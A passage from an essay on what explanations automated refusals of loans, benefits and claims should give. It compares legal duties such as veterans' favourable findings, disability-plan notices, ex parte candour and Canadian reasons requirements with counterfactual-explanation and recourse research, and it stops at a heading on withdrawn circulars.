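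Suppose a veteran files a claim for hearing loss. The VA accepts that the veteran worked beside artillery and now has poor hearing, but sees no medical evidence that the noise caused the loss. The notice should list the noise and the poor hearing as favourable findings, and give the lack of medical evidence linking the two as the reason for the denial. The veteran can then concentrate on getting a doctor's opinion about the cause.

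The department's findings on the noise and the hearing loss also remain binding. Under section 5104A of the U.S. Code, *Binding nature of favorable findings*, later decision-makers in the department must accept a favourable finding unless clear and convincing evidence rebuts it. This applies whether the veteran asks a more senior official to look again at the same evidence, files a supplemental claim, or appeals to the Board of Veterans' Appeals. The veteran generally has a year to take one of these routes.

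Favourable findings are less than a best case, but they are more useful in one respect because they have legal force. A lender could write an excellent best case about the hospital letter and, with no such force behind it, ignore it when the applicant asked for a review.

The VA has not always complied. In *Cowan v. McDonough* (2022), an army veteran argued before the U.S. Court of Appeals for Veterans Claims that the notice of a decision about his knee lacked the required items. The decision had a section headed "Favorable findings", but it left out at least two apparent findings, which the judges noticed only by comparing different parts of the decision with the evidence. They said that expecting veterans to do such "legal gymnastics" defeated the purpose of the law. Many veterans have no representative to do it for them.

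The judges allowed the VA to put the required items in enclosures instead of the letter. They sent the case back because the Board had not properly answered Cowan's complaint. They did not decide whether the notice was unlawful or had harmed him. Judge Allen agreed with the result but would have required more. He thought Congress wanted the notice to flag the important information in a dense decision, yet the VA's letters before and after the change in the law were essentially identical.

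The VA Office of Inspector General's *Review of Automated Decisions for Veterans’ Service-Connected Death Claims* (2026) found a much larger gap in automated decisions on claims from the survivors of veterans who died because of their service. The software extracts data from scanned documents, applies fixed rules and writes the decision and the letter. It granted about 8,100 claims in the year to August 2024, and the auditors estimated from two samples of 80 that at least 7,000 of the notices lacked favourable findings. The letters' "Findings of Facts" section typically referred survivors to a generic attachment about the law.

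The staff responsible agreed with this finding in May 2025, and 20 further decisions from that autumn showed similar errors. Their quality checks had missed the problem because the checklist for automated decisions didn't cover favourable findings. It mainly covered whether the software had read the data correctly and reached the right result.

All of these notices granted the benefit. Claims that the software could not grant went to staff, so the audit gives no error rate for denials. The omissions still matter, because a finding the claimant was never told about is hard to rely on in a later dispute. The audit also illustrates how a fault in the software's template can affect thousands of notices, whereas an official who forgets the favourable findings spoils only one. A single correction to the template could also fix the fault for everyone.

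In another review, the VA Office of Inspector General recommended standardised letters for when the VA withdraws its recognition that service caused a disability. Standard wording can guarantee a heading, but the text under it has to come from the individual file.

The legal effect of an incomplete notice is less clear. The advocate Hillan Sosa told the public radio station WFDD (2026) that a denial without one of the required items is not a final decision. If so, people could still pursue claims that they thought they had lost long ago. The *Cowan* judges did not settle this. The Inspector General's auditors checked whether the letters contained the required items, including favourable findings, but not whether claimants understood them or won more appeals because of them.

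### Disagreeing with the claimant's doctors

Many American employers provide plans that pay workers who become too disabled to work. When a plan refuses a claim, its administrator has to follow detailed federal rules about what to tell the claimant, set out in the eCFR's *Claims procedure*, the government's online text of the regulation. The notice must describe any further material that would complete the claim and explain why the plan needs it. It must also explain why the plan disagreed with, or did not follow:

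- the views of the claimant's own doctors, and of vocational professionals who assessed the claimant, if the claimant presented them;
- the views of medical or vocational experts whom the plan itself consulted about the refusal, whether or not it relied on them;
- a decision by the Social Security Administration, which runs the federal disability programme, if the claimant presented it.

The duty about the plan's own experts is unusually demanding. If the insurer's consultant thought the claim was sound, the plan has to disclose that opinion and explain why it did not follow it. A claimant can submit a letter from a doctor and insist on an answer, but without this rule might never learn what the consultant thought.

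The Department of Labor's *Claims Procedure for Plans Providing Disability Benefits* introduced the stronger version of these rules in 2016. United Policyholders' *Reforming Disability Claim Procedures Under ERISA* describes the department's reasoning. Officials were concerned about "expert shopping", in which an insurer passes over experts who would support payment and relies on ones who would support refusal, and thought a duty to explain the disagreement would help. They did not expect plans to defer to a favourable Social Security decision, but they wanted a more detailed justification when the plan and the agency defined disability in functionally the same way.

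An insurer that uses AI could shop for a favourable opinion much more cheaply, by running a claim through several models, or through one model several times with different instructions, and keeping the answer it preferred. The regulation covers medical and vocational experts, and a model may not count as one. An equivalent rule for AI would make the insurer disclose any run that favoured the claimant and explain why it decided otherwise. Such a rule could also apply to the disagreeing models of Reingold and colleagues, so that a lender rejecting an applicant would have to disclose that a second model had approved them.

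A claimant must normally finish the plan's internal appeals before suing. If the plan fails to follow the rules strictly, the claimant can go straight to court. Courts often defer to an administrator's discretion, but the law treats the claim in this case as refused without any exercise of discretion, so the court has nothing to defer to. The regulation excuses minor breaches that cause no harm, but only if the plan had a good reason, was exchanging information with the claimant in good faith and does not regularly breach the rules.

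### When only one side is before the judge

In an *ex parte* proceeding, a lawyer asks a judge for an order while the other side is absent, for example to freeze money before its owner can move it. Because the opponent isn't there to correct a one-sided account, Rule 3.3(d) of the American Bar Association's Model Rules requires the lawyer to tell the judge every material fact the lawyer knows that would enable an informed decision, including facts that hurt the client. *Candor in Ex Parte Proceedings* explains that the judge has to consider the absent party's position as far as reasonably possible, and depends entirely on the lawyer for the facts. States adopt binding versions of the Model Rules, and the one published by the Nebraska Judicial Branch includes the same duty.

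The American rule covers only facts, so the lawyer doesn't have to argue for the absent party. English courts expect something much closer to a best case. Someone who applies for an order without telling the other side owes the court "full and frank disclosure", which includes drawing attention to the main points the absent party would be likely to make, even though the applicant wants that party to lose. A court that later discovers a serious breach can cancel the order.

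A human reviewer who receives a recommendation from software may be in the same position as the judge. If a clinician sees only a summary of the patient's notes and a proposed refusal, the patient is in effect the absent party. A duty of candour would require the summary to include anything in the notes that supports treatment. The duty would have to cover the whole file, because a rule limited to information the software had processed would let a lender leave out the hospital letter if its formula had not processed it.

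### Answering the losing side's main arguments

Judges in England must give reasons that let the parties see why one of them won and the other lost, as the Court of Appeal held in the leading case, *English v Emery Reimbold & Strick* (2002). According to the case summary *Judge's Reasons Must Show How Reached*, a judge need not mention every factor, but must identify the issues that were vital to the conclusion and explain how they were resolved. Hill (2026), in *Court / Tribunal duty to give adequate reasons for decision (Collatory Case)*, quotes a later judgment on the duty's purpose, which is to let the losing party know why they lost and consider whether to appeal.

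An appeal court that finds a judge's reasons inadequate can order a retrial. Estates Gazette reported a land dispute in which the trial judge considered all the witnesses honest but did not explain why he preferred one side's case. The appeal court ordered a retrial, saying he should have dealt with whether that side had exclusive possession of the land.

Canadian courts apply a similar duty to officials, who resemble an AI decider more closely than trial judges do. In *Canada v. Vavilov* (2019), the Supreme Court of Canada called for a "culture of justification" in official decisions. It upheld a ruling in favour of Alexander Vavilov, a Canadian-born man whose citizenship certificate an official had cancelled after his parents turned out to be Russian spies.

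In *Mason v. Canada (Citizenship and Immigration)* (2023), the Supreme Court of Canada quashed a tribunal's decision partly because it did not address critical points raised by the man it ruled against. Earl Mason, a foreign national, had fired a gun during an argument in a bar. Officials wanted to treat him as inadmissible to Canada on "security grounds", although nobody alleged any link to national security. The appeal tribunal decided that the law required no such link, without addressing Mason's points about the wording of the statute and the wide consequences of reading it that way. Mason could have faced deportation, and the Court applied a principle of "responsive justification", under which the reasons must reflect how much the person stands to lose.

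The Court also quashed a decision against another man, Seifeslam Dleiow. The official who decided his case had followed the tribunal's interpretation in Mason's case, so the decision had the same defects.

A decision-maker can mention an argument without answering it. Canadian Lawyer's *The new grappling game of administrative law* describes a decision to send a man back to Somalia despite an Oxford scholar's opinion that the militant group Al-Shabaab would see him as a non-believer, or even a spy, and torture and kill him. The official touched on this opinion but, a federal court found, failed to grapple with what removal would mean for the man. A language model can easily make the same mistake, because it can summarise every document in a file without any of them affecting its answer.

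The duty to answer arguments covers only central ones. Lerners' *Just Be Reasonable* discusses a case in which an adjudicator decided that service pay was an "allowance" without addressing a definition of the word that favoured the opposite conclusion. Most of the appeal judges excused this because the point had not been central to the respondent's arguments to her and would not have decided the matter, but a dissenting judge thought the omission left a meaningful gap. The difference between answering an argument and stating the best case is therefore large for anyone without a lawyer. If the loan applicant never mentions being in hospital, a lender that only has to answer the applicant's arguments does not have to address it.

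### What carries over to an AI decider

| Duty | Writer and readers | What the text must contain | If it is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Anders* brief | Defence lawyer, for the court and the client | Anything that might arguably support the appeal | Courts may reopen the appeal, but states can use other procedures |
| Veterans' notice | VA, for the claimant | Favourable findings, unmet elements and, where applicable, criteria for a grant | The Board may have to reconsider; the effect on a denial is disputed |
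| Disability-plan refusal | Administrator, for the claimant | Why the plan did not follow certain doctors, experts or agency decisions; what would complete the claim | The claimant can usually go straight to court |
| Candour without an opponent | Lawyer, for the judge | Material facts, even if adverse; in England, also the absent party's likely points | Discipline, or in England loss of the order |
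| English judgment | Judge, for the parties and the appeal court | How the judge resolved the vital issues | Possible retrial |
| Canadian official decision | Official, for the person and the reviewing court | An answer to the person's central arguments | A court may quash the decision |

None of these duties requires a decision-maker to write the best case against their own decision. An *Anders* lawyer has reached a conclusion against the client, and an English lawyer who sets out the absent party's points wants the order, but in both cases a court decides. Decision-makers themselves only have to list findings or answer arguments. Requiring a lender's AI to include the applicant's best case when it refuses a loan would therefore go further than the law has gone with human decision-makers.

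The precedents fit better when software recommends a refusal and a person decides. Under an *Anders* rule, the software in Medicare's WISeR pilot would have to send the reviewing clinician the strongest argument for the treatment. The patient would get a copy and time to respond. The clinician would also have to read the patient's records, as the court reads the case record in a criminal appeal. Otherwise the clinician would consider only the arguments the software had chosen.

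Duties about content carry over most easily, because someone can check them against the file. A program could list every medical opinion in an insurance claim and block any refusal that departs from one without giving a reason. It would be harder to check whether the reason is good, or whether it affected the result. Binding findings are also easy to transfer. Once the lender accepts that the applicant was in hospital, it can store this as a settled fact that later reviewers and later versions of the model must accept. However, the lender might be slower to accept favourable findings because they would bind it later.

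Other features depend on the writer's professional duties. Souter valued the *Anders* brief because it came from a lawyer with a duty to search for anything that might help the client. That lawyer can also face discipline or a claim of ineffective assistance. A model instructed to argue for the applicant has the lawyer's task but none of these obligations, and the organisation that runs it may gain from refusing the applicant. One could instead hold the organisation responsible for a poor search, much as the disability rules hold the plan's administrator responsible for the notice.

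The duties also depend on someone with the power to act on a breach. In criminal appeals a court examines the case whatever the lawyer thinks of it. Under most of the other duties, the affected person has to notice the omission and complain, which is difficult for someone who doesn't know what the text should have contained. Legislators could copy the sanction from the disability rules and require any refusal without the required text to go to an independent reviewer, who would give the original decision no weight. They could also follow the Canadian courts and demand more when the person has more to lose. A refusal of cancer treatment would then need a fuller answer than a refusal of a store card.

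The decision against Dleiow was overturned because it borrowed reasoning that had left Mason's arguments unanswered. His case suggests that many software decisions could be affected, because a lender's model may apply the same reasoning to every applicant with a missed payment. A court that followed the Canadian approach could then find the same defect in each refusal.

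## The view that a counterfactual explanation is enough

Some researchers think a lender that writes "we would have approved your loan if you earned 2,500 more a year" has told the applicant most of what they need to know, even though it hasn't argued against its own decision or disclosed how its model works. Software can generate such statements, which gives this view a practical advantage over the legal duties in the previous section. In 2025 the EU's highest court also indicated that a similar statement could satisfy European data protection law. However, the methods that make the advice in these statements more practical can remove the facts a person would need to contest the decision.

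### Why this rather than that

Miller (2017), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, draws on research in philosophy and cognitive science suggesting that people explain an event by comparing it with something that did not happen. "Why did this happen?" usually means "Why did this happen rather than that?", even if the speaker leaves out the second half. Miller calls the expected alternative the foil. If Elizabeth opens a door, one could ask why she opened it rather than leaving it closed, why she opened the door rather than the window, or why she, rather than Michael, opened it. Each question needs a different answer, even though her action is the same.

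The question "why this rather than that?" is often easier to answer than a plain "why?". *Explainable AI* (2017) cites the philosopher Peter Lipton's argument that answering it requires understanding only the difference between the two cases, not all the causes of the event. So a lender whose model contains millions of interacting values can leave them all out of its explanation if it can say what separates the applicant from somebody it would have approved.

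The lender still has to guess which comparison the applicant has in mind. If a colleague with the same salary, job and debts got the loan, the applicant may want to know why the lender treated the two of them differently. The answer is the missed payment, which "earn 2,500 more" leaves out. Another applicant may wonder why the lender refused outright rather than offering a smaller loan. Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter (2019), in *Explaining Explanations in AI*, argue that explanations should be interactive as well as contrastive, and that researchers should develop methods to make decisions easier to contest. An interactive system could let applicants choose their own comparison.

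### The smallest change that flips the decision

Much of this view rests on an earlier paper by the same researchers, *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017). They proposed that organisations give a counterfactual explanation to anyone who asked for one, even if the decision was favourable or a human had taken part in it. The explanation was meant to help people understand the decision, give them grounds to contest it, and show them what to change to get a better result in future. The researchers argued that it could do all this without explaining the internal logic of the model.

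To find the explanation, software looks for an altered version of the person's file that is as close as possible to the real one but gets the desired score. If x is the real file, x′ the altered one, f(x′) the altered file's score and y′ the score needed, the software chooses the x′ that minimises:

λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

The first part is a penalty for missing the target score, and λ (lambda) sets how heavily that penalty counts. The second part, d, is the distance between the two files. Wachter and colleagues suggest adding up the changes in all the features after dividing each change by that feature's typical spread:

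d(x, x′) = sum over all features of |change in the feature| ÷ (typical spread of the feature)

Their measure of spread is the median absolute deviation. For income, this is the median of the gaps between each person's income and the median income, so a few very rich people hardly affect it. Dividing each change by the spread for that feature puts thousands of pounds and years of employment on a common scale. Adding up the sizes of the changes, rather than their squares, tends to produce explanations that are easier to read because they alter only one or two features.

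Suppose the spreads for the loan applicant are 10 for income (in thousands), 5 for debt (in thousands) and 2 for years in the job, ignoring the missed payment for now. The target is 0.5 and the real file scores 0.4. If λ is 10, the software leaves the file unchanged, because the penalty for the shortfall is only 10 × 0.1² = 0.1 and any change would increase the distance by more than it reduced the penalty. If λ is 125, the best altered file has an income of 42,250 and a score of 0.49. If λ is 1,250, the income is 42,475 and the score is 0.499. The software keeps raising λ until the score is close enough to the target, and the income approaches the 42,500 in the letter.

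### How the measure of distance picks the advice

The same applicant could reach 0.5 by owing 2,000 less or by staying in the job another year. The software recommends a higher income only because that change has the shortest distance, and the distance depends on the spreads.

| Change that brings the score to 0.5 | Distance if the spreads are 10, 5 and 2 | Distance if the spreads are 5, 10 and 2 |
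|---|---|---|
| Income rises from 40 to 42.5 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Debt falls from 12 to 10 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Years in the job rise from 2 to 3 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

With the second set of spreads, the letter would tell the applicant to pay off 2,000 of debt. Two lenders with the same scoring formula could give the same person different advice because incomes or debts vary more in one lender's data than in the other's. Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019) give a similar example in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, where a year in a job is equivalent to $5,000 of income in one lender's data and $10,000 in a competitor's. Neither figure measures how hard it would be for a particular applicant to earn more or stay longer.

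Wachter and colleagues saw the same effect in their own tests. They trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grades and entrance test scores, then asked what changes would give each student an average predicted grade. One Black student had a grade average of 3.3 and a test score of 28. When the distance measure ignored how widely each feature varied, the counterfactual was a white student with a grade average of 5.3 and a test score of 28.9. With the measure they preferred, the counterfactual was also a white student, with a grade average of 3.3 and a test score of 33.5. They describe that measure as a first choice that organisations should refine for each use, and they recommend giving people several counterfactuals.

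The missed payment doesn't fit this method well. People miss a whole number of payments, but software that allowed fractions would give the applicant a target of 0.875 missed payments, which brings the score to exactly 0.5. The law school software made the same kind of error, assigning students fractional and even negative values for race until the researchers restricted the values to 0 and 1. The method also fails if more than half of a lender's applicants have never missed a payment, because its measure of spread, the median absolute deviation, is then zero and can't be used as a divisor.

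A lender could fix both problems and would probably still leave the missed payment out of its letter, because the applicant can't change the past. But the missed payment is the applicant's ground for contesting the decision, so an applicant who relied on the letter would miss the one point that could win a review.

### Restricting the advice to what people can do

Ustun, Spangher and Liu (2018), in *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification*, made that omission systematic. Instead of the closest altered file, their software looks for the least costly action that would get the person approved:

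minimise cost(a; x), where f(x + a) = approval and a is in A(x)

Here a is a change to the facts about a person, and A(x) is the set of changes that this person could make. The set can exclude changes in age, allow gaining a degree but not losing one, and require a whole number of credit cards. The lender can also choose a cost function that reflects how hard each change is. One that Ustun and colleagues propose treats a rise from the 90th to the 95th percentile of income as harder than a rise from the 50th to the 55th.

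For the loan applicant, A(x) would exclude reducing the number of missed payments and allow years in the job only to increase. The software could then list the three remaining options in what Ustun and colleagues call a flipset, which they suggest adding to American adverse action notices. An applicant with a fixed salary could ignore the income option and pay off some debt instead.

The method can also prove that a person has no way to get approved. The search proposed by Wachter and colleagues can't do this, because it can miss an answer that exists. For linear models, which add up weighted features as the loan formula does, the software used by Ustun and colleagues took less than a tenth of a second to return either the easiest action or a proof that none existed. They have no such proof for more complex models.

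A proof of this kind is more useful to a regulator than any single letter. Ustun and colleagues trained several versions of a credit model on data about 30,000 people, and some versions left part of the population with no way to get credit. They traced this to a feature that recorded whether a person had *ever* defaulted on a loan, and suggested replacing it with one for recent defaults. Other versions gave everyone a way to get approved and were almost as accurate as the best one.

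Sometimes the change that would reverse a decision is unrealistic. If the loan applicant had missed three payments instead of one, the lender could truthfully write that an income of 82,500, more than double the applicant's salary, would bring approval. Ustun and colleagues found that the choice of training data can have a similar effect. They trained one model on a broad population and another on the same data without anyone under 35. To be approved, the median young adult who was refused had to move at least one feature by 14 percentile points under the first model and 66 under the second. A lender using the second model could send accurate letters to young applicants and still leave most of them with no practical prospect of a loan.

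### When one change brings others

An altered file in which only income rises may describe a situation that the applicant can't bring about. Someone who changes jobs to earn more also goes back to zero years in the job. If the loan applicant followed the letter and found a new job that pays 42,500, their score would be 1.7 + 0 − 0.6 − 0.8 = 0.3, which is lower than before. The new job would have to pay 47,500 to make up for the lost two years. Barocas and colleagues use income and length of employment to make this point, and add that the applicant may not know that length of employment counts.

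The income the applicant needs also falls the longer they stay in the same job. After six months, an income of 41,250 is enough, because the extra half-year adds 0.05 to the score. After a full year, the applicant needs no raise at all, so working overtime that year to earn another 2,500 would make no difference to the loan decision.

In *Algorithmic Recourse*, Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020) include such side effects in the calculation. They also look for the action that takes the least effort, but they check whether the file would be approved after updating it with all the action's effects. This requires a causal model, a set of equations describing how some features influence others.

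Their example is a lender that approves anyone whose salary plus five times their savings reaches $225,000. The applicant earns $75,000 and has $25,000 saved, for a total of $200,000. A counterfactual explanation would recommend a salary of $100,000 or savings of $30,000. But people in the example save 30% of their salary, plus or minus a personal amount. The software then takes these steps:

1. It works out the personal amount from the applicant's present file. Thirty per cent of $75,000 is $22,500, so this applicant saves $2,500 more than the rule predicts.
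2. It changes the salary to a trial value, such as $85,000.
3. It recalculates the savings as 30% of $85,000 plus $2,500, which is $28,000.
4. It scores the new file, which reaches $85,000 + 5 × $28,000 = $225,000.

A raise of $10,000 is therefore enough, rather than the $25,000 given by the simpler method. Karimi and colleagues prove that, if the causal model is right, the action they find never takes more effort than one taken from a counterfactual explanation. They also tested the method on 50 people whom a model had rated as poor credit risks in a German dataset. Advice based on counterfactual explanations required 39% more effort on average with one type of model and 65% more with another. Under that advice, one 32-year-old man would have had to wait six years for approval, compared with one year under the causal method if he also borrowed $800 less.

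Those percentages depend on how the researchers measured effort and on causal equations they estimated from the data. Real lenders rarely know how the different parts of an applicant's finances affect one another. Wachter and colleagues anticipated this problem in 2017, arguing that accurate causal models are hard to build and harder to explain to the public. They added that someone who only wants to check a file for mistakes doesn't need a causal model. If the lender has recorded the wrong income, the applicant's savings habits are irrelevant to the correction. Causal models improve advice about recourse but add little for people who want to contest a decision.

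### What a short letter assumes about the applicant

Barocas and colleagues identify other assumptions behind counterfactual explanations that better mathematics won't remove. One is that the loan is the only thing at stake. An applicant who reads "stay in your job for another year" may be considering a new job with better health insurance, and would be foolish to turn it down for the loan. The lender could give more suitable advice if it knew about the applicant's health, family and plans, but most people would not want it to collect that information.

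Another assumption is that moving towards the target always helps. A model might rate people with two to four years in a job as reliable borrowers and those with five or more as unreliable. An applicant who overshot the target would then be worse off. The decision may also have more than two possible results. A borrower who wants a cheap loan learns little from a letter on how to qualify for an expensive one, and may not realise that a cheaper loan was possible.

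One remedy is for the lender to offer a range of counterfactuals, as Wachter and colleagues recommend, and let applicants choose the one that suits them. Ustun and colleagues suggest listing the features that must not change, or asking for slightly more than the minimum change so that a small setback elsewhere doesn't prevent approval. Some companies already provide online simulators that let people try out changes to their credit records.

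All these remedies require the lender to disclose more. The loan applicant's three options, for instance, show that 2,500 of income, 2,000 of debt and one year of employment count equally in the lender's formula. From this, a competitor could work out the relative weights of three of its four features. Reconstructing a larger model would take many more letters, and Wachter and colleagues think that limiting the number of counterfactuals would protect trade secrets. Barocas and colleagues doubt that companies will adopt explanations that might eventually reveal their models.

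### Advice that goes out of date

Lenders regularly retrain their credit models, and a counterfactual explanation describes only the model that made the decision. Suppose the loan applicant gets a raise to 42,500 and applies again, but the lender has raised its threshold to 0.6 because of a recession. The application scores 0.5, as the lender predicted in its letter, but the lender refuses it because the applicant would now need to earn 45,000.

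Wachter and colleagues suggest that the lender could keep using the old model for that applicant, or agree by contract to approve the loan if the applicant meets the stated terms within a fixed period. Either commitment would benefit the applicant, but the lender might have to make a loan that looks too risky on its latest evidence, so it would probably keep the period short. A six-month limit would not help somebody who needed another year in the job.

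Researchers have also tried to find advice that stays valid when the model changes. *RecourseBench* (2026), a framework for comparing recourse methods, cites several attempts. The simplest approach is to recommend more than the minimum, so the lender might suggest 45,000 when 42,500 would be enough today. If the threshold never rises, though, the applicant has worked for an extra 2,500 that the loan did not require.

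Retraining matters less to someone contesting the original decision. The old model would have approved an income of 42,500, so an applicant who already earned that much can still use the letter to have the decision corrected. The lender only needs to calculate the explanation when it makes the decision or keep a copy of the old model.

### Applicants who game the criteria

An applicant who learns that owing 2,000 less would bring approval could borrow 2,000 from a sister to pay off a credit card. The recorded debt falls to 10,000 and the score rises to 0.5, although the applicant owes as much as before. Lenders worry that precise explanations will encourage this. Barocas and colleagues regard it as a form of the side-effect problem, since the lender assumes that people will change a feature in one way and they change it in another. It isn't always clear whether such a change is legitimate.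 Karimi and colleagues mention borrowing from family as an ordinary way to increase a bank balance, but a lender might well call it cheating.

The objection is weaker than it looks where lenders already have to give principal reasons. An applicant whose notice cites "the amount you already owe" can already think of the loan from the sister, and the counterfactual explanation adds only the exact figure. Meeting a criterion that measures something real is also not gaming. An applicant who earns more and uses the extra income to clear debt has become a better risk, which is what the lender wants.

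The objection has more force when a model relies on features that people can change without becoming any more likely to repay. Ustun and colleagues give social media presence as an example. They suggest that a lender compare the easiest route to approval through income and similar features with the easiest route when superficial features are also included. If the second route is much easier, it is better to change the model, because some applicants will find that route even if the letter doesn't mention it.

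A lender could prevent gaming altogether by relying on facts that nobody can alter, but this would also prevent recourse. For example, applicants can't manipulate whether they have ever defaulted, so those who have can never overcome it.

### What the EU's highest court accepted

The Court of Justice of the European Union, in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), considered what people can demand under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). A mobile phone company had refused a woman, identified as CK, a contract that cost €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet found that she was not creditworthy. The agency told her that it had given certain social and demographic data equal weight, but the score it sent her suggested that her credit was very good.

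An Austrian court found the explanation inadequate. When CK tried to enforce that ruling, a second court appointed an expert, who thought CK needed the mathematical formula and the value the agency had assigned her for each factor. The expert also wanted her to have a list of other scores from the same period, so she could check whether the information was accurate. The second court then asked the EU judges what the law required.

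The judges held that CK was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles the agency had actually applied to her data. This right exists mainly so that people can give their point of view on an automated decision and contest it, which they can't do effectively unless they understand the reasons. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step would not be enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. The judges said that, for profiling of this kind, the Austrian court could find it sufficient to tell her to what extent a change in her data would have led to a different result.

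That is close to what Wachter and colleagues proposed, although the judges reasoned differently. In 2017 the researchers argued that the GDPR contained no binding right to an explanation and made no explicit link between explaining decisions and contesting them. They said organisations should provide counterfactual explanations anyway. The Court recognised a right to an explanation, tied it to contesting the decision, and suggested a counterfactual as one way to satisfy that right.

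The judgment doesn't clearly support a letter that says only "earn 2,500 more". The judges left the assessment to the Austrian court, and said that the explanation must let people understand which of their personal data the organisation used. The short letter mentions one feature out of four. A lender would face less legal risk if it explained how a change in each feature, including the missed payment, would have affected the result. The judgment doesn't limit the explanation to features that a person can change, and such a limit would be hard to reconcile with a right whose main purpose is to let people contest decisions.

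A further difficulty is that CK's scores conflicted, and a counterfactual based on the favourable one would not have explained the refusal. The judges said the agency had to explain how it reached the result it actually used, and why that differed from the one it sent her. They also rejected an Austrian rule that generally denied access to information when a trade secret was at stake. An organisation that wants to protect a secret must show the information to the regulator or a court, which then decides how much the person may see.

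### When the rule itself is wrong

A counterfactual explanation takes the decider's rule as given. It can be true whether that rule is sound or faulty, so it can't help the applicant tell which it is. Suppose the lender meant to subtract 0.50 for a missed payment, but somebody typed 0.80 by mistake. With the intended figure, the applicant would have scored 0.7 and got the loan. The letter would still state that an income of 42,500 would have brought approval, and the software would confirm that this was valid.

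Wachter and colleagues have a good answer when the data is wrong. An organisation may hold thousands of records about a person and need not say which of them affected the decision. If a counterfactual explanation mentions income, the applicant knows to check the income record first and has a strong case if the figure is wrong. But this works only if the explanation mentions the record that contains the error. An explanation that mentions only income doesn't help an applicant whose debt figure wrongly includes a closed credit card, which is another reason to give several counterfactuals.

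A counterfactual explanation can sometimes expose a bad rule too. Explanations from the law school network showed that Black students would have had better predictions if they were white, which is evidence that race affected the result. But Wachter and colleagues warn that even if an explanation doesn't change race, that doesn't show race was irrelevant. They say that testing a system for discrimination requires statistics about many decisions.

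Restricting the advice to things people can change would remove even this evidence. Nobody can change their race, so the students would have read only about their test scores. Barocas and colleagues fear that such explanations could hide a decision that depended largely on race, and persuade the people affected that the result had been within their control. The loan applicant faces a milder version of this problem when the letter recommends a higher income and leaves out the missed payment.

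A lender could avoid this by giving two kinds of counterfactual, one for recourse and one for contesting the decision. The second would cover the features that made the most difference, whether or not the applicant could change them. For example, the lender might write, "We would also have approved your application if you had not missed a payment. If there is a reason why that payment should not count, please tell us." The lender would not have to make any argument, and an applicant who had been in hospital would probably know at once what to write.

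A counterfactual explanation still leaves the applicant to supply the reason in their favour. The loan formula doesn't read the hospital letter, so a search for the nearest approved file would never find it. A language model could read the whole file and write a counterfactual about the letter, but that counterfactual might not be true of the formula that made the decision. If the applicant had forgotten the letter, or assumed that the lender had already considered it, neither counterfactual would correct that.

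## The view that only the actual reasons should be given

The third group would give only the actual reasons for the refusal, without the argument for the applicant or advice on what to change. American credit law has worked roughly this way for decades, and the view has become more persuasive now that language models can write a convincing justification for almost any decision.

### Why a rejected argument is not a reason

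An argument that did not persuade the decider is not a reason for its decision, and including it may mislead readers about what the decider weighed. For example, a loan applicant who thought the lender had already considered their hospital stay might not send a reviewer the letter about it.

Supporters also worry that the paragraph might persuade someone to spend weeks on an appeal that the lender is certain to reject. It could make the actual reason harder to notice, too. The best-case letter in the loan example has one sentence on why the lender refused and three on why it should have approved. And if the lender calls a missed payment "poor evidence of whether you will repay", the applicant's lawyer can quote that in court.

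Some of these worries are stronger than others. The lender can put the real reasons first, under their own heading. Hope is false only if the appeal can't succeed, and the hospital argument could succeed with a reviewer who is free to set the score aside. The legal risk falls on the lender, and if the argument is good, the applicant arguably should be able to use it. But a lender that fears being quoted will probably write a weak case, which could be worse for the applicant than none.

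### Principal reasons in American credit law

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires American lenders that refuse credit to give specific reasons or tell applicants that they can ask for them. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) administers the detailed rules, known as Regulation B. According to the CFPB's official commentary, *Comment for 1002.9*, lenders must disclose the principal reasons, and these must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". The rules set no fixed number of reasons, but the CFPB thinks that more than four are unlikely to help.

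If a lender refuses an application based on a scoring system, it can cite only factors that the system scored. If a person decides, the reasons must relate to what that person reviewed in the applicant's record. If the score is neither a clear pass nor a clear fail and a person then refuses the application, the reasons must come from both the scoring and the person's review.

The sample forms in the CFPB's *Appendix C to Part 1002* show how brief a notice can be. One has a checklist of 23 reasons, such as "length of employment" and "bankruptcy", with a space for others. A lender can't tick an item that is only close to its actual reason. If it counts only bank references, for example, it has to write "insufficient bank references", because "insufficient credit references" would be inaccurate.

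The rules require accuracy but very little explanation. A lender can write "length of residence" without saying that it was too short. If the age of the applicant's car was a principal reason, the lender must disclose it, even if the applicant can't see how it relates to repaying a loan. In Kolářová and Schmude's terms, the applicant gets a description of the decision but no justification for it.

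The commentary does not stop a lender from adding a best case under a separate heading, since the restrictions apply to the statement of reasons. But the lender would have to keep the two apart, because listing the hospital letter among its reasons would make the notice inaccurate.

### Choosing the reasons from a score

Even with a simple formula, a lender has to decide what makes a factor a principal reason. The letter in the loan example named the missed payment and the debt, because those two terms lower the score. The CFPB's commentary describes two other methods, both of which compare the applicant with other people. One looks for the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average for people who only just passed. The other uses the average for all applicants. With invented averages, the results for the loan applicant are:

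| Factor | Applicant's points | Average, just passed | Gap | Average, all applicants | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | +1.6 | +1.5 | +0.1 | +2.0 | −0.4 |
| Years in job | +0.2 | +0.5 | −0.3 | +0.4 | −0.2 |
| Debt | −0.6 | −1.1 | +0.5 | −0.5 | −0.1 |
| Missed payments | −0.8 | −0.4 | −0.4 | −0.2 | −0.6 |
| Total | 0.4 | 0.5 | −0.1 | 1.7 | −1.3 |

Under the first method, the main reasons are the missed payment and the short time in the job. Debt isn't a reason, because people who barely passed owe more than this applicant. Under the second method, the main reasons are the missed payment and income. The CFPB accepts either method, as well as any other that produces substantially similar results. But a letter that named debt as one of its two reasons would be hard to defend under either method.

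A lender that promises to give only the actual reasons for a refusal still has to choose whom to compare the applicant with, because a factor counts as a reason by comparison with somebody who did better. Lenders can also select the wrong reasons without noticing. Hudson Cook's *CFS Bites of the Month 2025 Annual Review* reports that CFPB examiners found car lenders that had not checked whether their methods of selecting reasons produced accurate results.

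### The withdrawn circulars

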